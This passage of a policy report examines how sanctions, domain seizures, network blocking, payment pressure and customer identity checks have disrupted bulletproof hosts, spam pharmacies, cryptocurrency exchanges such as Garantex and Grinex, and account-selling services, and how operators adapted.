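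On 19 November 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore. They also listed Aeza's new director, another employee, and sister companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Britain sanctioned Aeza itself that day, Willkie notes. Britain's National Crime Agency had worked with OFAC on the July measures, but a British company apparently would not have broken British sanctions by serving Aeza between July and November.

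Aeza's customers hardly needed to find a new seller, because Aeza moved its IP addresses for them. The second round of sanctions confirms that Aeza was still operating in the autumn, but not how many customers had left by then. That round gave suppliers five more names to refuse, but the two governments took twenty weeks to add them, far longer than it takes to register another company.

Stark Industries had moved even earlier. The European Union sanctioned it on 20 May 2025, but the plan had leaked to the press in Moldova and the EU, and Stark began to reorganise its network up to a month before the sanctions. It then re-emerged under a Dutch company, WorkTitans, with little interruption for customers. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) concludes that sanctions on such hosts do not work unless several governments enforce them and RIPE NCC steps in. RIPE NCC, based in Amsterdam, allocates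 internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Losing its addresses would hurt a host more than losing its company name, but taking them away would require RIPE NCC, a registry, to judge its members' customers.

In May 2026, Dutch investigators arrested two men and seized 800 servers in a case about infrastructure linked to Stark, Martin reports. The investigators said another company had taken over this infrastructure after the sanctions.

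### Media Land outlasts the sanctions

The same day the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore, they and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another host in St Petersburg. The three governments accused it of serving the ransomware groups LockBit, BlackSuit and Play. Attackers had also used it to flood American critical infrastructure with traffic, according to The Record. The sanctions also covered its sister companies and its general director, Aleksandr Volosovik, who sold hosting on criminal forums under the name Yalishanda.

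Media Land's infrastructure extended to China, the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *US Charges Russian Individuals and Firms for Running Cybercrime Services*. The November sanctions directly bound American suppliers, but Dutch and Finnish suppliers are subject to EU law. The EU sanctioned Volosovik, Media Land and its sister company ML Cloud eight months later, on 13 July 2026.

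The next day American prosecutors made public an indictment that a grand jury had returned in December 2024 against Volosovik, two colleagues and the two companies. Prosecutors often keep such charges secret, hoping that a defendant will travel to a country that extradites. The US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* puts the victims' losses at more than $62 million. The department also offered a reward of up to $10 million for information about the defendants' associates with links to foreign governments.

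By then a Russian criminal case had interrupted Volosovik's business. In late April 2026 a customer complained on the criminal forum Exploit that the service had been down for several days, and the forum banned Volosovik. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes a court record dated 30 April showing that a Moscow court had placed him under house arrest in a case concerning illegal dealing in payment instruments and related fraud. The record, as Intel 471 describes it, does not connect the case to the foreign sanctions. Volosovik had kept the service running for five months after the sanctions were imposed.

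The service that failed was a *fast-flux* network. A customer's domain name points to a rented machine that forwards visitors to a hidden server. The host keeps switching the name to different rented machines, so removing one achieves little. Just before the outage, Intel 471 tracked 2,240 customer domains that led to 179 addresses at 19 hosting companies. One Russian company supplied 29 of the machines, while some others supplied only one.

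In June, 1,439 of the domains were still active, and 1,156 of these still led to machines that Intel 471 had linked to Volosovik. The firm gives this share as about 80%, which is correct for the surviving domains but falls to 52% when measured against the original 2,240. A fair estimate of the damage would use a figure between the two, because many of the 801 domains that disappeared would probably have done so within two months anyway.

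Intel 471 considers it possible that someone else was maintaining the network or that the machines kept running unsupervised. In either case, removing the operator affected the infrastructure much less than removing the machines would have.

Some customers left, partly because they had lost confidence in Volosovik, and former associates were ready to serve them. A seller called reming, reportedly once a reseller for Volosovik, launched a fast-flux service after the outage and advertised better reliability for the same price as earlier services. It charged $80 for one domain name and soon had hundreds of domains on its machines. Another seller, fluxy, had started a similar service in March using some of the same infrastructure as Volosovik.

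The unchanged price suggests the loss of Volosovik did not make this kind of hosting scarce. Intel 471 expects a more fragmented market, in which authorities have more sellers to track. It also thinks the new sellers may be less careful at first than the veterans, which could make them easier to investigate. One veteran, ccweb, appears to have stopped selling publicly and now deals with customers privately.

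### Virtualine loses its domain

The United States kept widening its campaign in 2026. In June the FBI announced a 60-day effort against cybercriminals and the services they rely on. The Treasury also sanctioned First VPN Service, which sold ransomware groups a way to hide their connections (US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*).

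On 27 October prosecutors in Virginia announced that they had seized virtualine.net, the website of a host that also traded as Secury, Massgod and Omegatech, among other names. Virtualine had told a forum user in 2024 that customers could use it for any illegal activity except terrorism and "child contents". Prosecutors say it nevertheless knowingly hosted a forum where users sold sexual images of adults and children and could hire hackers to steal more. It kept the forum online despite notices from police in three countries, an American child protection organisation and a victim's lawyer, and then helped the forum's operators build a second site. These details come from the US Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026).

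By March 2026, Virtualine had begun advertising an "additional protection plan" for customers who were the subject of an official police request. Virtualine would move the customer's infrastructure to another shell company, supposedly unconnected to it, and switch the server back on. Aeza had used much the same method to keep operating.

TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, compared Virtualine with the dozens of other bulletproof hosts it follows. Virtualine was not among the largest by total income, but in 2026 it had received more money that TRM could attribute to illicit sources than any other. It took almost one-fifth of all such payments to these hosts. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports TRM's breakdown of the direct payments to Virtualine that year:

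| Source of payment | Share of direct payments |
|---|---|
| A Russian drug marketplace | nearly 44% |
| A sextortion scheme (blackmail with intimate images) | nearly 17% |
| A cryptocurrency mixer, which hides where coins come from | almost 13% |
| Ransomware | nearly 5% |
| Cybercrime services | 3% |
| Malware | 2% |

These shares measure money, which is a poor guide to harm. Hosting is a small expense for a ransomware gang, and the 5% included payments from at least five groups, among them Qilin, INC and DragonForce. The comparison between hosts also depends on which wallets TRM can identify, so a host with equally criminal but more careful customers would appear to receive less criminal money.

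The court's seizure order gave the authorities control of one domain name. Unlike an OFAC sanctions listing, it did not by itself bar carriers, data centres or banks from doing business with Virtualine. Martin reported that the Justice Department had announced no criminal charges and had not named the operators.

TRM cautioned that losing a domain affects how customers find and reach a service. The loss does not show that the operator has stopped working or that customers have lost their servers. The prosecutors' announcement supports this, since it states that Virtualine was still hosting the forum's second site. The Russian outlet CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026) reported that Virtualine had also lost most of its servers. The American announcement describes only the domain seizure, so the claim about the servers needs better evidence.

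A week after the seizure, Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan*, found no evidence that Virtualine had restored any customer's service. Wes also warned that a site's reappearance does not necessarily mean Virtualine has recovered. A customer with backups and money can rent a server elsewhere without Virtualine's help.

### Blocking a host without blocking its neighbours

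Network operators can refuse traffic to and from a bulletproof host's addresses without waiting for a government to act. The joint guidance of November 2025 advises internet providers and security staff on how to do this, and warns against the simplest method, blocking the host's whole autonomous system (AS).

A bulletproof host often spreads its rented machines over many networks, so that they make up only a small part of each. To block Volosovik's fast-flux service by network, an internet provider would have had to cut off 19 hosting companies and all their other customers, in some cases because of a single machine. The service could then have rented machines from another company. Blocking a host that has its own autonomous system (AS) harms fewer bystanders, but the host can get a new AS number within a week.

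CISA and its partners therefore recommend keeping a list of addresses and address ranges that are malicious with high confidence, drawn from several sources of threat data. A filter on a range keeps working when the host moves that range to a new AS. But legitimate companies may later take over the same addresses, so whoever keeps the list has to review it regularly and remove ranges that have changed hands. CISA and its partners also ask providers to record why they set up each filter, tell their customers about it and respond quickly to complaints of wrongful blocking. Providers could let customers opt out of the filters or opt in to the stricter ones.

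The guidance also suggests that internet providers agree on a common code of conduct. If a network housed a bulletproof host, the others would block all its malicious address ranges for a fixed period, such as 90 days. They would then ask the network or its upstream provider to confirm that the abusive customers had gone. If neither had acted, they would block the ranges for another period. Providers could write the code into the contracts under which they exchange traffic, so that a network that ignored it would risk losing its connections.

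The plan would make the pressure that worked on McColo in 2008 more predictable by stating how long it lasts and giving networks that clean up a way to return. But the plan is voluntary, so it works only if enough providers join, and a provider that stays out can attract the customers the others refuse.

For new customers, the guidance recommends a thorough KYC check that requires the customer to send back a code. Bulletproof hosts often use email addresses and phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them, so they could not return the code. The check might have slowed down a newly registered company like Hypercore, though it would have passed part of the check with real company papers.

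The agencies hope that blocking will push criminals towards legitimate providers, which answer complaints and court orders. This happened to a small extent after Volosovik's outage, when some customers left for other providers. Cloudflare was the most common destination, with 84 domains, and others went to Amazon or DigitalOcean. Intel 471 stresses that these moves do not mean the companies knowingly support criminals. Investigators can serve a court order on Cloudflare, but other networks can hardly block it because so many legitimate websites depend on it.

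### The Italian collective that sanctions closed

Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective founded in 2001, provided email and web hosting designed to protect the privacy of activists, journalists and civil society groups. On 26 August 2026 OFAC listed it as a terrorist organisation, alleging that its encrypted email, hosting and other services supported violent antifascist groups. The American organisation that runs the .org registry suspended the collective's domain, and financial companies restricted its accounts. On 6 September the collective announced that it was closing. It hosted about 16,000 email accounts, 1,500 websites, 5,500 mailing lists and 10,000 blogs (CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request*).

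On 13 October Dutch police took one of the service's servers from a data centre in Amsterdam, in response to an American request for legal assistance. They were copying its contents to send to the United States and planned to return the server. The service had already closed, so the sanctions, rather than the seizure, had cut off its users. The seizure also raises a privacy concern, because the police have not disclosed which of the copied information they will hand over.

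The collective closed in eleven days, whereas Aeza and Media Land kept operating for months. The collective depended on an American-run domain ending, banks that follow American sanctions, and a public name its users knew and trusted. A criminal host plans for the loss of its name and can continue under another. Sanctions may therefore do the most damage to organisations that operate openly, whether or not the accusations against them are sound.

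The authorities can reply that they accused Autistici/Inventati of supporting violence, and that a provider should not escape responsibility because it also has peaceful users. Their argument is stronger against bulletproof hosts. Virtualine received complaints about sexual images of children from January 2026 but kept the forum online, so further complaints would have achieved nothing, and each month of delay harmed more victims. The seizure of its domain also had a court's approval, unlike the disconnection of McColo.

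OFAC did not need a court's approval to list the collective. The US Treasury says that anyone on the list can petition for removal, and that sanctions aim to change behaviour, not to punish. A successful petition would unfreeze a company's accounts and let suppliers deal with it again, but would do little for the owners of 16,000 email accounts whose provider had closed before OFAC could reasonably have decided the case. The guidance on blocking handles this risk better because it asks providers to weigh the harm to legitimate traffic before they set up a filter.

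## Payments: card-processing banks and cryptocurrency exchanges

Financial companies helped to close Autistici/Inventati within days by restricting its accounts. Virtualine took cryptocurrency, which doesn't need a bank's approval, but TRM Labs could trace much of it.

Pressure on payments has most hurt sellers who collect money from the public. In late 2011, web shops that advertised by spam began losing their bank accounts after complaints to card networks such as Visa, and many sellers of pirated software gave up. In March 2025, a stablecoin issuer froze the wallets of Garantex, a Russian-run cryptocurrency exchange, forcing it to suspend business. Its successor, Grinex, was soon handling about as much money. Attackers who only have to pay a hosting company are harder to stop than these shops or exchanges.

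### Following spam to the bank

Much of the spam of 2010 advertised pills, fake luxury watches and pirated software. Its senders usually earned a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale, from an affiliate programme, a business that designed the web shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) investigated which of the services behind these sales would be hardest to replace.

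From August to October 2010, researchers gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam, which came partly from anti-spam companies and partly from botnet programs they had captured. Their software visited the advertised sites and grouped pages with similar content. The researchers then matched the shops to 45 affiliate programmes, which together used 69,002 domain names.

On 27 October, the Grum botnet delivered an advertisement for Viagra. The advertisement led to a domain name that a Russian registrar had sold nine days earlier. A machine in China directed visitors to the shop, which ran on a server in Brazil, and the payment page was on a machine in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later, a package arrived from Chennai, India.

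In a card payment, the issuing bank gives the customer the card, the acquiring bank holds the merchant's account and receives the money, and a network such as Visa connects the two. The researchers could identify the acquiring bank only by buying something. They used a different prepaid Visa card for each order, and the card issuer gave them records that named the acquiring bank.

They attempted 120 purchases. The issuing bank authorised 76, and 56 of those settled, meaning the money moved. Almost half of the failed orders were with one programme, ZedCash, which may have become suspicious of so many purchases. The shops delivered all but seven of the settled orders.

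The 76 authorised orders went through only 13 acquiring banks. Three of these, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. This is a share of advertising rather than sales, because the researchers weighted each shop by how often it appeared in spam. They also assumed that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which their repeat orders supported with two exceptions.

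### Why a bank was harder to replace than a domain

A spammer could buy domain names in bulk for under $1 each, rent a virtual server from a bulletproof host for as little as $30 a month, and replace either in minutes. But Levchenko and colleagues could find no intermediary that would provide a merchant account in less than five days, and getting one directly from a bank could take weeks.

Acquiring banks are slow to take on merchants because they have to refund customers who dispute a payment if the merchant has disappeared. Many banks therefore refuse online pharmacies. Those that accept them charge more and hold back part of the revenue, commonly 10% for 90 to 180 days. A seller that loses its account after a complaint can lose all of this money, a loss it does not face when it has to replace a domain. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, put the likely loss at more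 than $1 million in many cases.

The sellers could not easily do without cards either. Only Visa and Mastercard reached most Western customers, and one large online pharmacy had received over 95% of its revenue through card networks.

Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after their main study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, and most of them moved to a bank the researchers had already identified. Three of the largest pharmacy programmes moved to the only new bank, which was also in Azerbaijan. Few of the world's thousands of banks would knowingly take this business.

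The researchers proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain payments to the acquiring banks that served spammers, as they already did with some online gambling payments. With a few test purchases, investigators could update the list of acquiring banks faster than the sellers could open new accounts. The researchers expected political resistance, but they thought pressing the acquiring banks directly would probably be too slow. The sales might not be illegal in those banks' countries, where many people shared the spammers' view that the West was protecting its own companies from competition.

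### Complaints from brand owners

The pressure came through the card networks instead. In 2010 brand owners, payment companies and the White House official responsible for intellectual property agreed on a faster way to deal with counterfeit sales. A brand owner orders its own product from a suspicious shop and sends the evidence to the card network. The network identifies the shop's acquiring bank and tells it to act or face a fine. A bank that keeps breaking the rules can lose the right to serve merchants.

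Visa also tightened its rules in June 2011. It classed pharmacies as high-risk and required banks to have $100 million in equity capital before signing new contracts with high-risk online merchants.

McCoy and colleagues had been making test purchases for over two years, so they could observe the effects of brand owners' complaints. They attempted 676 orders from 25 pharmacy and 15 software programmes, and 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints made from November 2011. An account named in a complaint nearly always stopped appearing in their purchases within 30 days.

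PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy programme, had one account at a bank in Mauritius and another at TBC Bank in Georgia when a brand owner complained in mid-November 2011. Both accounts disappeared within two months, and PharmCash opened a new one at each bank. After another round of complaints, it lost those too and moved to two banks in China.

Accounts also close for other reasons, so McCoy and colleagues compared what happened after an account with a complaint disappeared and after one without a complaint did:

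| Next purchase from the same programme | After accounts without a complaint (185) | After accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | about 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but they had much less effect on whether a programme could take payments at all, except among software sellers. For software sellers, purchases stopped succeeding after 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 without. For pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints made no visible difference to their survival. These numbers are small, but they fit what the sellers were telling each other.

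In late November 2011 OEMPay, a programme that sold pirated software (known in the trade as "OEM") through spammers, told them that its bank had "stopped working" and that it would close while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", and a week later that all such programmes had closed. Pharmacies were worried but mostly still open. The following March, one of their spammers complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

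One large software company pursued every programme and every new account the programmes opened. Even a bank that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to accept a customer who would draw a complaint within weeks. Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacy business was larger and more profitable.

The complaints were probably not the only cause. Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the four banks that served most software programmes, was caught in a banking crisis at about the same time. Some test purchases may also have failed because the seller suspected the buyer was an investigator. But OEMPay's announcement and the forum posts are good evidence that many software sellers could no longer take cards.

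### What the sellers tried next

Any customer could now be an investigator, so some pharmacies began to check their buyers. One programme asked new customers for photo identification, such as a copy of a driving licence, which many refused to send. A spammer who worked for the programme reported that only about 10% of orders were going through.

Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products, so the company no longer had the right to complain about them and they kept their accounts. Pharmacies increasingly disguised what they were selling. In 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments in the study carried the correct category code, but by the study's last two months almost 70% carried a false one. The false codes gave banks another reason to close the accounts, even without a brand owner's complaint.

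Some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, by all accounts without success. Spam shops depend on thousands of customers who have cards and could easily buy elsewhere, so a shop that requires an unfamiliar payment method loses most of them.

Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, have to take money from the public. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that undermining their payment system could limit their activities and made accepting payments riskier.

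McCoy and colleagues found strong evidence that complaints hurt sellers. They counted accounts and purchases but not spam emails, so their study doesn't show how much the complaints reduced spam.

### Garantex and the wallets that Tether froze

Ransomware gangs do not need to accept card payments, because a company that wants its files back will buy cryptocurrency if the gang insists, however inconvenient that is. The gang's difficulty is turning the coins into money it can spend, which usually requires an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrencies for each other and for ordinary money.

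Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange founded in 2019, was registered in Estonia but operated mostly from Moscow and St Petersburg. Estonia withdrew its licence in February 2022 after finding serious failures in its controls against money laundering. The United States sanctioned the exchange on 5 April 2022. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World’s Largest Darknet Market*, more than $100 million of its transactions involved criminals and darknet markets, including almost $6 million from the ransomware gang Conti.

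Garantex operated for nearly three more years. American prosecutors allege that it kept changing its wallet addresses so that American exchanges would not recognise its payments, and that some American businesses dealt with it unknowingly. It processed at least $96 billion between April 2019 and its closure, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*.

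Much of the cryptocurrency trade uses stablecoins, and Garantex held a lot of USDT, a stablecoin worth one dollar. Tether, the company that issues USDT, can block any address that holds it. On 6 March 2025 Garantex announced that Tether had blocked wallets containing more than 2.5 billion roubles (just under $30 million). According to Interfax-Ukraine's *USA seizes domains of Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex, freezes $26 mln* (2025), the exchange then suspended all its services, including withdrawals.

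The US Secret Service seized three of Garantex's domain names the same day, and German and Finnish police seized its servers. American investigators already had copies of those servers, including the customer and accounting databases. They also froze over $26 million, which may include some of the money Tether had blocked. The US Department of Justice thanked Tether for its help.

The frozen wallets held a tiny fraction of what Garantex had processed over the years. But an exchange has to return its customers' coins on request, so even a modest freeze can stop it from trading. Renting another server could not replace the frozen funds, or the revenue that banks withheld from the pill sellers.

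Prosecutors charged two administrators, Aleksej Besciokov and Aleksandr Mira Serda, with conspiracy to launder money. Indian police arrested Besciokov. His lawyer said he died of a heart attack in a Delhi prison that August while awaiting extradition. The United States offered $5 million for information leading to Mira Serda's arrest.

### The business moves to Grinex

Grinex, an exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan, appeared soon after Garantex closed. The US Treasury and two blockchain analysis firms say Garantex moved its customers there and kept the business going with A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the rouble.

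Grinex appears to have taken over almost all of Garantex's business. It moved $7.29 billion between 6 March and 14 August 2025, or $1.33 billion a month, according to the analysis firm Global Ledger. Garantex moved $96 billion over its whole life, an average of about $1.35 billion a month. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from two organisations that may have used different methods, and Garantex was probably busier in its last years than in its first.

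The United States sanctioned Grinex on 14 August 2025, along with Garantex executives and companies connected to A7A5 (Digital Policy Alert, *Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on Garantex, Grinex*). Over the next three months, Grinex's volume fell by nearly two-thirds, to about $471 million a month, and its dealings with high-risk parties fell to less than 2% of the money in either direction. This second cut-off had more effect than the first, at least on Grinex itself. Global Ledger adds that Grinex came to rely more on licensed exchanges, which could lose their licences.

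Some of Garantex's business had already moved to other services. ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025) describes an investigation by the exiled Russian branch of Transparency International into two other services, Exved and MKAN Coin. Exved arranges cross-border payments for Russian importers. The investigators posed as a fictitious electronics exporter, and Exved accepted them within 30 minutes. Its agent gave them the address of a wallet that had processed over $112 million and received money from a sanctioned Garantex wallet. MKAN Coin exchanges cryptocurrency for cash through the messaging service Telegram and has branches from Spain to Brazil. Leaked documents indicate that a former chief executive of Garantex was behind it.

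A7A5 may be the more important adaptation, because its holders do not depend on Tether. Fortune (2026) reported that the coin recorded roughly $93 billion in transactions in its first year. This total overstates how much money users moved, because it can count the same money each time it passes between wallets. A rouble coin is also less useful than a dollar coin for paying foreign suppliers. The EU banned all transactions in A7A5 in October 2025, according to PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*.

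The cryptocurrency exchange Grinex stopped operating in April 2026, but it is not clear that sanctions were the cause. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone stole $13.74 million from Grinex on 15 April and that the exchange blamed Western intelligence agencies. In its statement, quoted by The Insider, Grinex also complained that it had faced sanctions and blocked wallets since its launch.

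The thief quickly changed the stolen USDT into coins that Tether cannot freeze. The analysis firm Chainalysis said this was typical of criminals but raised the possibility that insiders had staged the theft. The sum was less than the exchange's daily turnover when Global Ledger measured it after the sanctions, although turnover is a poor guide to reserves. TokenSpot, another Kyrgyz exchange and probably a front for Grinex, was attacked at the same time. It lost less than $5,000 and reopened the next day.

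By then, governments were pursuing the exchanges that traded with Grinex. The analysis firm Elliptic had found in February that Rapira, an exchange registered in Georgia with an office in Moscow, had exchanged more than $72 million with Grinex. In May 2026 Britain sanctioned Rapira and three other exchanges, Exmo, Bitpapa and HTX. No public figures yet show how much of Grinex's business has moved to other exchanges since April.

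### Where a cryptocurrency payment can be stopped

Payments are hardest to stop when the owner keeps the cryptocurrency in their own wallet. Such a wallet is essentially a secret key, a long number that authorises payments. The computers that run the Bitcoin network process any payment with a valid key, without checking who sent it. A program, including an AI agent, can hold a key as easily as a person can. There is no abuse team to contact, and the authorities can take the coins only if they get hold of the key. German police seized bitcoin worth $25 million this way when they shut down the darknet market Hydra in April 2022.

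Licensing authorities, courts and sanctions offices can put pressure on a cryptocurrency exchange because it holds its customers' coins, can ask for identification and needs a bank to pay out ordinary money. They can do this only if the exchange operates somewhere they have influence. Garantex, for example, lost its Estonian licence but continued operating from Russia.

A stablecoin issuer has the most direct power, since it can freeze coins in a wallet even when only the owner has the key. Tether and Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, can both do this. In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to the Venezuelan state oil company, its largest freeze up to then, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them in this way. The Grinex thief's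 haste suggests that criminals take the risk of a freeze seriously and that an issuer may have only minutes or hours to act.

*StableAML* (2026) puts the total value of frozen USDT at over $4 billion. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) gives a lower figure, $1.41 billion, at least partly because it covers a selected set of 1,990 addresses and counts only what they held when they were frozen. Some were already empty or nearly empty.

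Over 94% of the freezes in that second study had no corresponding public OFAC listing. Some may have followed a private police request or a theft report, but without a public listing, outsiders usually cannot check the reason. Card networks, by contrast, act on a complaint from a named brand owner, and the seller can argue with its bank. Circle reserves the right in its terms to freeze coins at blocked addresses, and a customer whose coins it freezes by mistake has to persuade the company or go to court.

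A freeze at an exchange also affects customers who have done nothing wrong. When Garantex suspended withdrawals, every customer lost access to their coins. American prosecutors provided an email address for people with a claim to the frozen money.

The seller and its payment processor are the last businesses that can stop a cryptocurrency payment. Either can refuse all cryptocurrency, or only coins from addresses linked to crime, but many hosting companies have done neither. American payment companies processed many of the bitcoin purchases that the GRU made under invented names.

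Legal risk can discourage people even where nobody can block a transaction. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides a person's coins among those of other users. It runs as a program on several blockchains, and no company can switch it off. OFAC sanctioned it in August 2022. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) examined three blockchains and found that transactions fell by more than 90% on each within a month. Use did not recover even after the United States lifted part of the sanctions in March 2025. When cautious users leave a mixer, it becomes less useful to everyone else because there are fewer coins to hide among. An ordinary bitcoin payment between two people does not depend on other users in this way, so sanctions would probably discourage it much less. The study counted all users together, so it cannot show whether criminals left as readily as others.

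### Collecting money and spending it

The pill sellers had to accept whatever payment method their customers already used, which gave two card networks power over the whole trade. A ransomware gang can tell its victim how to pay, but it still has to change large sums into ordinary money. In both trades, receiving payments and turning them into income each involve a business that can refuse.

An attacker renting a server needs only one seller that accepts cryptocurrency. The sums are small. RedVDS, for example, charged $24 a month. The attacker doesn't have to convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money, because the host does that. Even if the authorities had closed every exchange like Garantex, a gang could still have paid its hosting bills with the cryptocurrency it received from victims.

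Buyers of infrastructure can get coins from victims, customers or employers, or by mining, as the GRU did for some of its coins. Those without these sources have to buy coins from an exchange or another seller, and a properly run exchange will ask for identification. Buyers who hold a stablecoin also risk having the issuer freeze it.

The host is then the main obstacle for a criminal who already has cryptocurrency. A host that stopped accepting it would also lose honest customers, including people without a bank card and people with good reasons not to give a company their names. It could instead keep accepting cryptocurrency and ask every customer for identification, since the payment doesn't identify the payer. Either policy would send some attackers to less careful hosts, and they would have many to choose from, unlike a pill seller looking for a bank.

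## Identity checks at sign-up and customer-identification rules for cloud computing

In 2021 commenters told the US Commerce Department that American cloud companies had no common standard for identifying customers, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. Criminals could buy ready-made email accounts from a group that had created about 750 million by December 2023, when Microsoft took it to court. They could also rent phone numbers from a Latvian service that police shut down in October 2025.

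In January 2024, the United States proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, even those renting a single cheap server. The proposal seems never to have become binding. A different American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires data centres to look into who owns their customers, but its main threshold corresponds to hundreds of advanced AI chips.

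### Storm-1152 and the price of an email account

Storm-1152 is Microsoft's name for a group based in Vietnam that created Outlook and Hotmail accounts in bulk and sold them. It also sold ways to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* puts the group's revenue in the millions of dollars. If that means less than $10 million, the group earned little more than a cent per account created. Microsoft says the buyers included Octo Tempest, an extortion group also known as Scattered Spider.

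In March 2023, so many false accounts signed up for free trials of a large Microsoft customer's services that the customer suffered outages. It responded by refusing all new sign-ups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses, which also shut out people with genuine accounts. An email check can be no more reliable than the email provider's own sign-up process, and Microsoft's had let through hundreds of millions of false accounts.

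Microsoft obtained a court order on 7 December 2023 and seized the websites where the group sold its services. Sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60%. Microsoft and its partners judged a similar share of sign-ups to be abusive, so the group was probably responsible for most of the abuse. Sean Farrell, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, said the group's activity dropped to almost nothing "for quite some time".

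Microsoft named three people as the operators but did not mention any arrests. The group came back with a new website, RockCAPTCHA, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit on 23 July 2024 to take control of it. The interruption therefore lasted less than eight months, and perhaps much less, because Microsoft does not say when the new site opened. The 60% figure covers only sign-ups at Microsoft, so it would not include buyers who switched to accounts at another company.

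### SIMCARTEL and rented phone numbers

Many websites ask a new customer for a phone number and send a code to it. The Latvian service rented out numbers from more than 80 countries, and customers could use them to register at more than 160 online services. It presented itself as a legitimate business.

On 10 October 2025 police from Latvia, Austria and Estonia, supported by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust, closed the service in an operation called SIMCARTEL. They seized five servers, two websites and 40,000 SIM cards in 1,200 SIM boxes (devices that hold many cards at once), according to the State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru*. The police estimate that the service helped its customers create about 50 million accounts. Finance Magnates' *Cybercrime-as-a-Service Network Taken Down in Europe* quotes Europol's figure of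 more than 49 million. That is about 1,250 accounts for every card seized, though the service had probably used many other cards before the raid.

Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests, including two suspects whom Estonia was investigating for extortion and arson. Latvian police detained five people over the phone service itself, of whom one went into custody and four remained free under restrictions.

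Some fraudsters who rented the numbers pretended to be a victim's son or daughter writing from a new phone. Others posed as buyers of second-hand goods or as police officers. About 1,700 victims in Austria lost at least €4.5 million, and about 1,500 in Latvia lost €420,000. The service had customers around the world, but the losses in other countries are unknown.

It is also unclear how much the operation reduced fraud, because there seem to be no published figures on how many of the 50 million accounts were closed or how many fraudsters found another supplier. The operators lost more than Storm-1152 did, since police made arrests and seized equipment and money as well as websites. But accounts that customers had already created may have kept working, because a website that checks a number only at sign-up does not detect when the number later stops working.

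### What each check demands of a buyer

The checks that sellers use can be put in a rough order, by how much each one demands of a buyer who wants to stay unknown:

| Check | What the buyer needs | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A mailbox | Someone can read messages sent to that address |
| Phone | A working number | Someone can receive codes sent to that number |
| Payment card | A card that works | A card issuer has approved the payment and may know the holder |
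| Identity document | A passport, licence or similar | The details match a document that appears genuine |
| Live person | A document and a person who appears on camera | Someone resembling the document's owner took part in the check |
| Company record | Registration papers and named owners | The company exists in law, and certain people are said to control it |

Email and phone checks show that a buyer can use an email account or phone number, but not who the buyer is. A payment card also involves the card issuer, which may have done its own checks on the cardholder. How much the issuer knows depends on the card.

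A company record takes the most preparation but is not always the most informative. For example, the sanctioned host Aeza used Hypercore, a real British company, to move its internet addresses. So the seller has to find out who controls a company and check that person too.

The stronger checks also drive away honest customers, as happened when the online pharmacy programme asked for photo identification. Pill buyers have more reason than most to want privacy, so a hosting company would probably lose far fewer customers, but even a small loss matters to a business with thin margins.

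A check that fails to stop a buyer can still leave records that help investigators later, as the GRU's purchases under invented names did.

### The proposal to verify foreign cloud customers

On 19 January 2021, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain records. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were.

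Three years later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", which means rented computing on which customers can run software they choose. This includes virtual private servers, whole physical machines, free trials and proxy services. It does not include domain name registration, so the ICANN and EU rules for domain buyers would remain separate.

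Under the proposal, a cloud company would collect the same minimum information from every new and existing customer:

- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
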